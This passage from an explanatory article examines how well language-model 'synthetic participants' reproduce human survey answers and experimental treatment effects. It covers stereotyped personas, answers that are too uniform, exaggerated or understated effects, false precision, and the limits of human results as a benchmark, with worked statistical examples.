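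Such a large correction also magnifies sampling error. The working paper's archive contained 476 treatment effects. If all of them entered the calculation and were independent, the 95% interval would be about 0.07 to 0.25 for the raw correlation of 0.16, and roughly 0.2 to 0.9 for the corrected correlation. GPT-4 may therefore have predicted ethnic differences in treatment effects fairly well or quite badly. For gender and party, where the raw correlations are near zero, the data provide even less reason to rely on the model.

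The *Nature* version reports on a related question, how accurate GPT-4 was within each demographic group. According to Bickley, it performed broadly well across groups, with some differences in accuracy that favoured white and Republican samples. Good accuracy within every group does not imply accurate interactions, as four invented treatments show:

| Treatment | Men, people and model | Women, people | Women, model | Interaction, people | Interaction, model |
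|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 7 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 11 | 9 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 14 | 13 | 15 | −1 | 1 |

The model's effects correlate with the human ones at 1 for men and 0.92 for women, but the interactions correlate at −1. The treatments differ so much in their average effects that a model can correlate highly with the human results in both groups just by predicting which treatments are strong. An interaction is the effect in one group minus the effect in the other, so the part that both groups share cancels out.

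Smaller studies had similar results. GPT-4o's verdicts on Zhu and colleagues' 108 interactions matched the human ones no better than chance. In the headline study, Gemma exaggerated the interaction between label and politics, while GPT-5.2 almost removed it. All the models used for these interaction results, except GPT-5.2, date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may have improved since.

### Baseline differences and differences in effects

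Groups can differ in two ways in an experiment, and a model can get either one wrong. A regression separates them:

y = α + γ·G + β·T + δ·G·T

G is 1 for members of one group and 0 for the other, and T is 1 for people who received the treatment. The coefficient γ is the **baseline difference**, the gap between the groups without treatment, and δ is the interaction. The next table gives an invented example with support for a policy measured from 0 to 100.

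| Sample | Democrats | Republicans | Baseline difference | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 → 64 | 40 → 44 | 20 | 0 |
| Synthetic, wrong baseline | 85 → 89 | 15 → 19 | 70 | 0 |
| Synthetic, wrong interaction | 60 → 68 | 40 → 40 | 20 | 8 |

The first synthetic sample greatly exaggerates how divided the parties are, but a researcher asking only whether the message works equally well in both would reach the right conclusion. The second sample's answers without the message are exactly right, so it would pass any test based on an ordinary survey. But a campaign that relied on it would stop sending the message to Republicans.

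Most of the evidence on groups comes from surveys without a treatment, so it concerns baseline answers rather than treatment effects. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, compared surveys of "digital twins", synthetic respondents modelled on individual people, with high-quality opinion polls. The synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly, and errors were especially common for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Its chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* reports that the synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

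Pew's result for Republicans may be compatible with the *Nature* paper's finding that GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for Republican samples, because Pew tested answers and the *Nature* paper tested treatment effects. A model can give a wrong estimate of how many Republicans support a policy and still predict how far a message will move them. The two studies also used different questions, so they do not show whether the models' accuracy for Republicans differs between baseline answers and treatment effects on the same topic.

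Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, found a more mixed pattern in ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The study prompted three leading models with personas defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment, and covered seven topics, from health to values. The models exaggerated differences between groups on some topics and compressed them on others, and they rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. They erased differences in reported access to services and other parts of daily experience, but exaggerated differences by education, sex and race or ethnicity on some questions. They were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

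The models' answers for specific groups were also less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another, equally large group support a policy. Using the average of 50% for both is off by 10 points for each group. A model that estimates 75% and 25% puts the groups in the right order but is off by 15 points for each. Any model that more than doubles the gap between the groups will be less accurate than the average.

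This baseline is hard to beat because it uses the average from the human survey, which a researcher who had replaced that survey would not have. A model could also do worse than the baseline if its estimates were too high or too low for everyone, even if the gaps between groups were right. But that kind of error would not explain why the models so rarely identified the groups that differed most.

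Two further tests bear on whether better prompts or other models might help. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared 18 models of very different sizes with a large American election survey. They found that synthetic respondents were weak in subgroup analysis, which advocates often cite as a strength, and severely sensitive to the wording of the prompt. After three mostly discouraging studies, the polling firm Verasight built the strongest pipeline it could for *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* The pipeline recovered the broad pattern of partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions, but still failed in tables that break the answers down by group. Verasight sells surveys of people and the Pew Research Center interviews only real people for its polls, so both have an interest in the outcome, but their results fit those of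 the academic studies.

### How stereotyping can create an interaction

A model that tends to give each persona the most typical answer could exaggerate some differences between groups and shrink others. If 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy, a model that always gives the most common answer produces 100% and 0%, and the gap grows from 20 points to 100. If the true figures are 70% and 55%, the model produces 100% for both groups, and the 15-point gap disappears. Actual models are less extreme, but Jang and colleagues' GPT-4o personas often came close.

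The same tendency can distort treatment effects. Suppose a message raises support from 45% to 55% in group A and from 30% to 40% in group B. A model that always gives the most likely answer would show support rising from 0% to 100% in group A and staying at 0% in group B. The researcher would find a 100-point difference between the groups' treatment effects, even though the effect is the same in both groups of people.

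Short personas may encourage stereotyping. A real Republican also has an age, a job and a religion, which lead that person to differ from the party on some issues. When the prompt mentions only the party, the model has to fill in the rest and may default to a typical Republican. The prompt also puts the party label just before the question, whereas a person answering a survey may not be thinking about party. Longer profiles might weaken both effects, but Pew's digital twins, whose profiles drew on many variables, still exaggerated the differences between groups.

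A stereotyped baseline can also produce a false interaction because responses can't go past the ends of the scale. Suppose support starts at 60% among human Democrats and 40% among human Republicans, and a message raises both by ten points. If synthetic Democrats start at 97% and synthetic Republicans at 15%, the message can add at most three points among the Democrats but can still add all ten among the Republicans. The researcher would report that the message works mainly on Republicans. Comparing the human and synthetic averages in all four cells, rather than only the interaction, would show that the error began in the baseline.

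## Why the direction can be right and the size wrong

In most of the comparisons so far, models predicted the direction of effects better than their size. A simple model of the errors shows how this can happen. Suppose that each synthetic effect s is a multiple of the human effect τ plus an error e:

s = a·τ + e

If the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, the synthetic effect has the right sign with probability

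P(right sign) = Φ(a·|τ| / σ)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If a = 2 and σ = 3 points, a treatment that moves people by 3 points produces an average synthetic effect of 6 points, twice what it should be, but the sign is right 98% of the time. If the treatment moves people by only half a point, the sign is right 63% of the time.

Multiplying a and σ by the same number changes neither percentage. A model that halves every effect (a = 0.5) and has errors of σ = 0.75 also gets the sign right 98% and 63% of the time. Sign agreement therefore depends on how large the errors are relative to the effects, so it cannot show whether a model exaggerates or understates those effects.

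The formula also explains why models match the direction of human effects more often in studies that score only significant human effects. Suppose half of the human effects in a collection are 3 points and half are 0.5 points, and the human estimates have a standard error of 1 point. With a = 2 and σ = 3, the synthetic and human estimates agree in sign for 76% of all effects. They agree for 95% of the effects that are significant in the human data, because nearly all of those are 3-point effects. This selection also raises the 90% figure in Hewitt and colleagues' working paper, which counted only significant contrasts.

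The factor a describes the shift in points. Many studies express effects in standard deviations (SD), which brings in a second ratio:

synthetic d / human d = (synthetic shift / human shift) × (human SD / synthetic SD)

The two ratios can have different causes.

### Answers that are too alike

Suppose a treatment raises the average answer by 0.5 points both among people and in a model, with 100 participants per group. If the human answers have a standard deviation of 2, d is 0.25 and the p-value is about .08. If the synthetic answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, d is 1 and the effect is about 7 standard errors from zero. An experiment with people would need 1,600 participants per group to put the effect that many standard errors from zero.

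The smallest shift that counts as significant also falls, from 0.56 points to 0.14. Narrow spread can therefore make a shift significant in synthetic data when it was not significant in human data, even if the model does not exaggerate the shift. This may account for some of the many false positives in Cui and colleagues' replications.

Park and colleagues found an extreme case when they reran 14 psychology studies with GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. They could analyse only eight because in the other six, at least 99% of about 1,000 runs without personas gave the same answer to a central question. They call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model responds to matters of opinion as if they had a right answer. In 1,026 of 1,030 runs, it chose the most conservative option for political orientation. In every run, it chose a kiss from a film star over $50, both when the prize was certain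 and when there was a 1% chance of receiving it.

Where the answers did vary, they sometimes varied very little. People tend to judge a gift as more generous when it is expensive for its kind, so an expensive scarf can seem more generous than a cheap coat that costs more. This effect had a d of 0.78 among people in Many Labs 2 and 9.25 in GPT-3.5. The difference between the mean ratings cannot exceed the length of the rating scale, so a d of 9.25 means the standard deviation was at most about a ninth of that length.

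Personas and newer models have reduced the problem but not removed it. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared the spread of human and synthetic answers in four public data sets. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) built 14,000 personas from European Social Survey respondents in 28 countries, using each person's demographics and 21 personal values, and asked each persona 15 attitude questions. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025), models with the profiles of 40 human subjects sold an item in 60 auction rounds, choosing a minimum price each time.

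The last column of the table shows how much the narrow spread would inflate Cohen's d if the model got the shift in points exactly right.

| Data | Model | Synthetic SD / human SD | Inflation of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues: 18 studies on one panel | GPT-4.1 | 0.63 | 1.6 times |
| Ahn and colleagues: survey of the same panel | – | 0.58 | 1.7 times |
| Ahn and colleagues: 40 held-out experiments | A model trained on 170 other experiments | 0.49 | 2.0 times |
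| Ahn and colleagues: 2016 election survey | GPT-3 | 0.99 | none |
| Suchecki and Florès: attitudes | Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 0.93 | 1.1 times |
| Suchecki and Florès: attitudes | GPT-5-mini | about 0.78 | 1.3 times |
| Feng and colleagues: minimum prices | GPT-4o | 0.50 | 2.0 times |
| Feng and colleagues: minimum prices | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.36 | 2.8 times |
| Feng and colleagues: minimum prices | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.33 | 3.1 times |

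The standardised effects that Cui and colleagues found with synthetic participants were two to three times as large as the human ones. Ratios like those in the lower half of the table could produce most of that difference on their own.

A higher temperature does not solve the problem. Feng and colleagues tried four settings from 0 to 1 and got consistent results. *Seeing Is Not Perceiving* (2026), a study of synthetic consumers judging marketing images, also found answers that were too uniform with every model, format, prompt and temperature it tested.

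One explanation for the uniformity is that a model gives the most likely answer for a persona instead of drawing at random from the answers of people who fit the description. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) calls this the accuracy-optimisation hypothesis. A model guessing one man's view on abortion will be right most often if it always gives the most common view among men, even if it has accurate information about how much men disagree. In the study, asking about many narrower subgroups and weighting the answers by subgroup size restored some variety on some questions. This suggests that the model contains information about disagreement that a single direct question doesn't bring out.

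Suchecki and Florès provide stronger evidence. They used a regression to estimate the typical human answer for each profile. Answers from Gemini and GPT-5-mini correlated more strongly with that typical answer (0.59 and 0.55) than real people's answers did (0.44). They correlated much less with the answers of the individual behind each persona (0.28 and 0.26).

The researchers also split the variance of the answers into the part that the persona's attributes predict and the rest. The figures are shares of the total human variance.

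| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Remainder | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

The models lack most of the variation among people with the same profile, but they exaggerate the differences between profiles (the stereotyping discussed in the previous section). These errors partly cancel, so Gemini's total spread is close to the human one even though more than two thirds of the individual variation is missing.

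Researchers often include participants' characteristics as control variables, so that the standard error depends only on the variation those characteristics don't explain. With Gemini, an effect with the correct size in points would then be about 1.8 times as many standard errors from zero as it should be, and with GPT-5-mini about 2.3 times as many. Without the control variables, the factors would be only 1.1 and 1.3.

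It is less clear why models behave this way. Suchecki and Florès point to Kirk and colleagues (2024), who found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common step in training chat models, reduces the diversity of a model's output. In Ahn and colleagues' comparison, the only data set with a human-like spread came from GPT-3, which predates that kind of training. But GPT-3 differs from the later models in many other ways, and Suchecki and Florès do not claim their results establish the cause.

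### False precision

Calling a model more times narrows the confidence interval around the model's effect, but does not estimate the human effect more precisely. Park and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to rerun a study in which participants imagine being a student in class and estimate how likely the teacher is to call on them. In Many Labs 2, people thought being called on was slightly more likely if they imagined they had not prepared (d = 0.18). GPT-3.5 produced a d of −2.49, with a 95% interval from −2.68 to −2.29. The interval is narrow because it rests on about 1,000 runs, but it is far from the human effect and has the wrong sign.

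Suppose 10,000 personas per group give an effect of 6 points, with a standard deviation of 10 within each group. The reported interval runs from 5.7 to 6.3, but it omits most of the uncertainty about the human effect. In the simple model from the start of this section, if a is 2 and σ is 3, and nothing else is known about the treatment, the best estimate of the human effect is 3 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 5.9. Adding more personas would narrow the reported interval but leave the interval for the human effect almost unchanged.

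An estimated effect can be the wrong size even when most of the individual answers are accurate. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues (2024) in which a language model's labels were 90% accurate. A regression using those labels gave an estimate that was biased by about 30%, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

The usual standard errors also treat every row of data as an independent person. Suchecki and Florès tested how much new information a repeated call provides by asking 1,000 GPT-5-mini personas the same questions three times. The variation between runs was only 12% as large as the variation among people with the same profile. According to their other figures, that is about 16% of the variance in GPT-5-mini's answers. The other 84% is common to all answers from the same persona. If a researcher assigns 100 personas to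 a group and asks each one ten times, the 1,000 answers contain about as much information as

1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.84) ≈ 117

independent answers. An analysis that treats them as 1,000 participants makes the standard error about three times too small. In Feng and colleagues' auctions, where repeated runs correlated above 0.99, a second run added almost nothing.

Writing new personas is better than repeating old ones, but they all still share the errors of one model and one prompt, and those errors can be large. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three small models from 2024 and 2025 to simulate an experiment that had randomly assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries to one of 11 climate messages or a control group. Including example answers from similar respondents in the prompt made Claude 3 Haiku's individual answers more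 accurate, but increased its average error in the messages' effects on pro-environmental action from 8.4 to 44.2 points on a 100-point scale. Adding personas would not have removed this error, because the whole sample used the same kind of prompt.

### Shifts that are too large

Narrow spread cannot explain an exaggerated effect measured in points. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) reports the clearest example, an experiment on environmental persuasion. About 1,200 Americans read a text or chatted with a language model that encouraged them to use less plastic and protect the climate. The researchers repeated this with two synthetic samples of about the same size, one with profiles taken from the human participants and one with invented profiles. All three groups answered the same questions before and after. The table shows the average changes,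 as percentages of each scale's maximum.

| Outcome | People | Profiles of real participants | Invented profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for climate policy | 1.4 | 5.0 | 10.1 |
| Intention to act | 0.7 | 10.7 | 18.7 |
| Sustainable consumption | 1.7 | 13.9 | 24.6 |
| Reported current behaviour | 0.1 | −20.9 | −16.6 |

Everyone received some form of message, so these changes were measured over a session, not against an untreated group. Among the human participants, chatting with the model had barely more effect than reading a static text.

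A constant factor a does not fit these results well. For the profiles of real participants, it would have to be about 4 for policy support, 8 for consumption and 16 for intentions. The results look more like a fixed push in the direction of the message, added whether or not people move:

s = a·τ + c + e

With a push of c = 10 points, a message that has no effect on people would still produce a synthetic effect of 10 points. The push also improves sign agreement when messages work as intended and worsens it when they backfire.

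In a pilot before the experiment, the team tested seven persuasion strategies on 15,000 synthetic participants and kept the four that seemed most effective. Among people, one of the four had a small but significant effect on intentions in the personalised chat, and the other three had very little effect. Across the four strategies, the human and synthetic changes in reported behaviour correlated at −0.97. Four points are too few to show that the model reliably reverses the ranking, and the human changes were so close to zero that their order may be mostly noise. The sign formula implies that a simulation is least informative when the true effects are tiny.

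Doudkin and colleagues suggest that the models miss people's resistance to change, such as entrenched beliefs and mental inertia. Others have proposed more specific causes, and the evidence for them varies.

A participant who works out what a study is about may give the answer the researcher seems to want. Psychologists call the cues that reveal a study's purpose demand characteristics. Among people, the problem may be smaller than it sounds. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) reports that Mummolo and Peterson (2019) told participants the hypothesis in tests with over 12,000 people, and the treatment effects did not change.

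Models might be more susceptible, because their training text includes many descriptions of experiments and their results. The last row of the table above fits this explanation. One conversation cannot change how much plastic someone has been using, and people's answers to that question stayed the same. The synthetic answers changed by a fifth of the scale, as if the model had given the answers expected of someone who had been persuaded. Doudkin and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards socially desirable answers. Such a bias is hard to separate from guessing the hypothesis when the desirable answer is also the expected one.

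Li and Ji came closer to a direct test by rewriting three of the climate messages, removing or reversing their persuasive force while keeping their structure. A model that infers the expected result from the topic alone should barely react to these edits. When they reversed the message about scientific consensus, GPT-4o-mini's estimates of its effect fell by 4.5 points for belief and 3.7 for policy support, so the content of the message mattered for attitudes. For action, removing the persuasive force raised the estimate by 3.5 points and reversing it lowered the estimate by 1.3, and the other two messages showed no consistent pattern either. The estimates for action could therefore still be guesses based on the topic.

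**Inattention.** Some people skim a text or forget it before they reach the questions, while a model processes all of it. If a message moves attentive readers by 5 points and only 60% of participants are attentive, the measured effect is 3 points. A model that reproduced the attentive readers exactly would have a = 1.67. Inattention could plausibly explain a constant factor, but it cannot explain much of the gap in the persuasion experiment, because Doudkin and colleagues had already excluded people who failed an attention check and finished in under three minutes, and the remaining participants still hardly changed their views.

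A person answering a question has habits, a budget and other worries that compete with the treatment for influence. A prompt contains only a short profile, the treatment and the question, so a model may give the treatment too much weight. Suchecki and Florès found that models give too much weight to parts of a prompt that are close in meaning to the question. When the question was whether the government should reduce income differences, the persona's view on treating people equally accounted for 67% of the variation that the profile could predict in GPT-5-mini's answers, compared with 14% in people's. Country of residence was a better predictor of people's answers. A treatment text is usually even closer in meaning to the outcome question than a line in a profile, so the same tendency could exaggerate its effect. However, the study had no treatment, so it supports this explanation only indirectly.

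**Synthetic participants' behaviour follows their attitudes too closely.** People often change their minds without changing what they do. In the climate experiment, belief in climate change and pro-environmental action correlated at only 0.11 across people. The correlation was 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers, and 0.75 when the prompt asked the model to reason from values to beliefs to behaviour. A message that changes a synthetic participant's opinion is therefore too likely to change their behaviour too. But this cannot be the whole explanation. When Li and Ji told the model that behaviour usually changes less than attitudes, the error for action fell by 2.1 points for one message, stayed about the same for another and rose by 8.1 points for the third, whose effect the model had already underestimated.

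### Details that change along with the treatment

Random assignment works with people because their circumstances exist before the experiment. Shoppers who see a high price have, on average, the same income and memory of past prices as those who see a low price. A synthetic shopper has only the circumstances given in the prompt, so the model has to infer the rest, partly from the treatment itself. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, argue that changing one detail of a prompt can therefore change what the model assumes about details the prompt leaves out.

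They tested this with 40 grocery products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price. First they asked GPT-4o-mini to fill in details that a random price should not affect. When the stated price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and the competing product, and a later expiry date. All three associations are reasonable in real shops, where a high price often means an expensive shop or general inflation. In an experiment, these details are confounders because they change with the treatment and also influence the decision.

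Suppose, with invented numbers, that purchases follow

P = α + β·(price) + γ·(rival's price)

with β = −10 and γ = 8 percentage points per dollar. If only the price rises by a dollar, purchases fall by 10 points. If the model assumes that the rival's price rises by 80 cents at the same time, purchases fall by only 10 − 0.8 × 8 = 3.6 points. If the assumed rise were more than $1.25, the effect would have the wrong sign. Other assumptions could exaggerate an effect. In the anger experiment, a model might take an angry reaction as a sign that the professional is also inexperienced, and lower the competence rating for both reasons.

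In causal notation, the experiment is meant to estimate P(purchase | do(price)), the probability of a purchase when someone sets the price. The model may instead estimate P(purchase | price), the probability of a purchase when the price happens to have that value. A prompt that states only the price could mean either. Gui and Toubia point out that no model can answer both questions correctly from the same prompt, so better models alone will not solve the problem.

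Their comparison with people supports the argument. About 1,000 Americans said whether they would buy the same products at randomly chosen prices, and their demand fell as prices rose. GPT-4o-mini's demand first rose and then fell, even when the researchers excluded the price of zero. Adding demographic personas only partly corrected the curve.

A difference in design may have contributed to the gap. Each person saw all 40 products, so someone who saw one product at twice its usual price and the next at a fifth of its usual price could tell that the prices were arbitrary. Each call to the model contained only one product and its price, with no other prices to compare.

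Stating the missing details in the prompt as a remedy creates a new problem that Gui and Toubia call focalism, in which a detail gains too much weight just because the prompt mentions it. When they specified a fixed price for a rival to Coca-Cola, the synthetic shoppers bought Coke whenever it cost no more than the rival and never when it cost more. Real shoppers are less consistent because they may not notice the rival's price or may prefer Coke. In a second data set, the researchers increased the number of personal characteristics in the prompt from 14 to 30, and the error first fell and then rose.

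They had more success with "unblinding", which means telling the model that the price was drawn at random and from what range. It reduced the error by between 1% and more than 60% for every OpenAI model they tried, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1. This supports their explanation. It is also evidence against hypothesis guessing as the main problem in this experiment, since a fuller description of the design should have made guessing easier.

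But their unblinded prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts what customers do. That turns a simulation into a forecast, and several studies have found direct forecasts more accurate for reasons unrelated to random prices. A cleaner test would keep the model as the customer and add only the information about randomisation.

The error was still large with the unblinded prompt. GPT-4o-mini's average error in the probability of a purchase fell from 0.53 with the original prompt to 0.40 with the unblinded one. Answering "50%" for every product and price would be off by at most 0.50. Training a model on human answers reduced the error much further, as a later section discusses.

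### When models understate effects

Some models' answers change too little when the question changes. This happened with simulated click rates for news headlines, and with the simulated gap between students' own comfort with campus drinking and the comfort they attribute to others. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) set out to show this weakness in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. Dillion and colleagues (2023) had found that GPT-3.5's moral judgments correlated at 0.95 with people's across 464 short scenarios. Schröder and colleagues suspected that the model recognised familiar wording, so they rewrote 30 of the scenarios, changing as little of the wording as possible while making the meaning very different.

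They randomly assigned 374 people to rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), which makes each pair a small experiment with the rewording as its treatment. Four models then rated both versions. Three of the pairs show how the answers differed:

| Original → reworded | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
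| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

On average, rewording moved the human ratings by 2.20 points. It moved GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75 and those of Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) by 1.18. It moved the ratings of Centaur, a version of that Llama model trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, only slightly more, by 1.25.

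A test with only the original scenarios would not have revealed the problem. Every model's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.97 or more on the original wording, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the new wording.

The pair about traps also shows that an effect can be too small in points and too large in standard deviations. GPT-4o-mini's rating rose by 2.37 points, compared with 4.02 among people. But its ten runs were so alike that the shift corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 9, while the human d is about 2. A reader who saw only d would conclude that the model exaggerates the effect more than fourfold. The ten runs didn't use personas, and using them would probably have added some spread.

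Schröder and colleagues conclude that psychologists should not use language models as participants. They argue that models generalise to text with similar wording rather than similar meaning, so changing one word has too little effect. The test is deliberately hard, and some of the new scenarios are absurd, such as closing an elevator door before an elderly mosquito can get in. The models are also old by now, and the larger shifts of the 70-billion-parameter model suggest that stronger ones may do better. Still, many real experiments depend on small differences in wording, and a new treatment is by definition something the model has not encountered.

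Effects can also shrink because the synthetic participants' baseline answers differ from people's. In Suchecki and Florès's data, 55% of people said they were hardly or not at all interested in politics, but only 5% of Gemini's personas and 8% of GPT-5-mini's did. About four fifths or more of the personas chose "quite interested". A campaign that works by winning over uninterested people could have little effect in such a sample, because it contains so few of them. Cui and colleagues' models gave safe answers on sensitive topics, which may cause a similar problem, because a model that gives the same answer in both groups shows no effect. Hullman and colleagues report that the share of main effects reproduced fell from 77% to 42% on such topics.

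Synthetic answers can also vary more than people's. Gemini's did on six of the 15 attitude questions, including all three about trusting others, and GPT-5-mini's did on two. On such a question, a correct shift in points would give a Cohen's d that is too small.

The wording explanation might account for both overestimated and underestimated effects. A model that responds to the amount of changed text would exaggerate the effect of a persuasive message, which adds whole paragraphs to the prompt, and understate the effect of the few words that Schröder and colleagues changed. Testing this would require treatments that affect people equally but change different amounts of text.

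## How far human results can serve as the benchmark

The comparisons so far measured a model's errors as its distance from a human result, which is itself an estimate. That result comes from one sample of people, and often from a study that a journal accepted because the result was significant. When a synthetic result differs from a published one, the synthetic result can therefore be closer to the truth, and both can be wrong even when they agree.

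### Two sound studies of the same effect

Suppose a treatment really works and two teams test it on separate samples of people, each with 80% power. Both find a significant effect with probability 0.8² = 0.64, and both miss it with probability 0.2² = 0.04. They reach the same verdict only 68% of the time, although neither team made a mistake. If w is the power of each study,

agreement on significance = w² + (1 − w)²

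If a model answered exactly as people do and its sample were the same size as the human study's, it would agree with that study no more often than this. With unlimited answers, it would always detect the effect, so its rate of agreement with a human study would equal that study's power.

| Power of each human study | Two human studies agree on significance | Two human studies agree on direction | Perfect model with unlimited answers agrees with one human study on significance |
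|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | over 99% | 90% |
| 80% | 68% | 99% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 95% | 50% |
| 17% | 72% | 73% | 17% |

When human studies have 17% power, two studies of the same effect usually agree because neither finds a significant result. A perfect model with unlimited responses would detect the effect every time, so it would contradict the 83% of human studies that miss it. Direction is a much more stable benchmark. *A statistical case for qualified scientific optimism* favours judging research by its ability to identify the direction of effects, and by that standard two studies with 80% power almost never conflict.

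Many replications start from published effects that were significant. If each true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero, power is 80%, so a perfect synthetic sample of the same size would reproduce 80% of the findings. Cui and colleagues' models seem to come close to that, having reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects. But a model that exaggerates effects can reproduce more significant findings than a perfect one. If it doubles every effect and the spread of its answers stays the same, each effect is 5.6 standard errors from zero and power rises to almost 100%.

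### Noise ceilings

The **noise ceiling** is the best score any predictor could reach, given the sampling error in the human benchmark. For a correlation, it is √R_h, where R_h is the reliability of the human estimates. To estimate R_h, a researcher can divide the participants at random into two halves, calculate every effect in each half and correlate the two sets of effects:

R_h = 2·r_half / (1 + r_half)

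If the halves correlate at 0.5, R_h is 0.67 and the ceiling is 0.82. A model whose effects correlate at 0.75 with the human effects is then close to the ceiling. If the human samples were large enough to raise the ceiling to 0.98, the same correlation would be well below it.

For individual answers, some researchers treat people's consistency with their own earlier answers as the upper limit on accuracy. Hullman and colleagues describe two examples. A team led by Joon Sung Park built simulations of 1,000 people from in-depth interviews. The simulations reproduced those people's General Social Survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Toubia and colleagues' digital twins reached 88% on the same kind of measure in behavioural economics experiments.

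The score divides the simulation's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. If people repeat 80% of their answers and the simulation matches 68%, it scores 0.68/0.80 = 85%. A simulation's accuracy can also exceed people's consistency. If someone choosing between A and B has an independent 80% chance of choosing A each time, they give the same answer twice only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). A model that always predicts A is right 80% of the time and scores 118%, even though it reproduces none of the variation in that person's answers.

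Repeating a whole survey gives a more direct comparison. Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr ran the same survey on plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves, with three human samples and 21 synthetic data sets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. According to *Consistently Wrong* (2026), a post on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, the synthetic samples could become surprisingly consistent with one another without matching the human results equally well.

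### How often human findings replicate

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration published replications of 100 studies from three psychology journals. While 97% of the original studies had reported a significant result, only 36% of the replications found one. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20.

A broader project found a somewhat higher success rate and a similar drop in effect size. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers replications of 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, in fields from economics to sociology. The replications produced a significant result with the same pattern as the original for 55% of the claims, or 49% when each paper counts equally. For another 9% of the claims, the result was significant but had the opposite pattern. The median effect size fell from r = 0.25 in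 the original studies to r = 0.10 in the replications.

Some of these replications may have missed real effects that are much smaller than the original papers reported. Their median power to detect the original effect was 99.6%, but if the true effect is 40% of the published one, as the two medians suggest, a study of that size has only about 45% power to detect it.

The success rate also depends on the criterion. The project applied thirteen criteria, which gave rates from 29% to 75%. The lowest rate came from checking whether the replication's confidence interval contained the original effect. The highest came from pooling the original and new data, which counts the original result as evidence for its own replication. A synthetic replication rate is comparable with a human one only if both use the same criterion.

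Even then, a higher reproduction rate is not necessarily better. Suppose 55 of 100 published findings hold up in new human samples. A model that reproduces 80 of the 100 must have reproduced at least 25 that did not hold up.

Effect size has the same problem. The two medians correspond to a Cohen's d of about 0.52 in the original studies and 0.20 in the replications. A model that produces 0.52 would match the original studies, but its effect would be about two and a half times as large as in the replications. A model that matches the replications would seem to understate the effect by 60% when compared with the original studies.

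Matching the larger figure is a fault because part of it comes from chance and from selecting significant results. A model can learn from its training text how people tend to respond, but this doesn't tell it how chance affected one sample. A model that reproduces the larger figure has either absorbed the published result or happens to exaggerate by the same amount.

Inflated human effect sizes can also make a model's exaggeration look smaller than it is. The standardised effects in Cui and colleagues' simulations were two to three times the published ones. If the published effects were twice the true size, the synthetic effects would be four to six times the true size. The preregistered survey experiments that Ashokkumar's team collected should be less prone to this inflation.

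### When the model finds an effect and people do not

Suppose an experiment with 100 people per group finds a d of 0.10, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.38, and a large synthetic sample finds a significant d of 0.30. The synthetic result could be a false positive. It could also be correct, since a human study of this size would miss a true d of 0.30 almost half the time (56% power). Or the true d could lie between the two estimates, in which case the human study was too small to detect it and the synthetic estimate is too high.

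More synthetic answers cannot settle the matter, but a new study with 1,000 people per group could:

| New human estimate | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.07 to 0.11 | Any real effect is far smaller than the model's |
| 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.23 | The first study missed a real effect, and the model exaggerated it |
| 0.29 | 0.20 to 0.38 | The first study missed a real effect, and the model got its size about right |

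Even a perfect model would contradict some null results from human studies. Suppose 60 of 100 tested effects are real and the human studies have 80% power. The studies would then produce about 50 null results: 12 real effects they missed and about 38 cases with no effect. A perfect model with unlimited answers would find significant effects in the 12 and, by chance, in about two of the 38, contradicting 28% of the nulls. If the human studies had only 50% power, the figure would be 47%. Cui and colleagues found rates of 68% to 83%, well above both.

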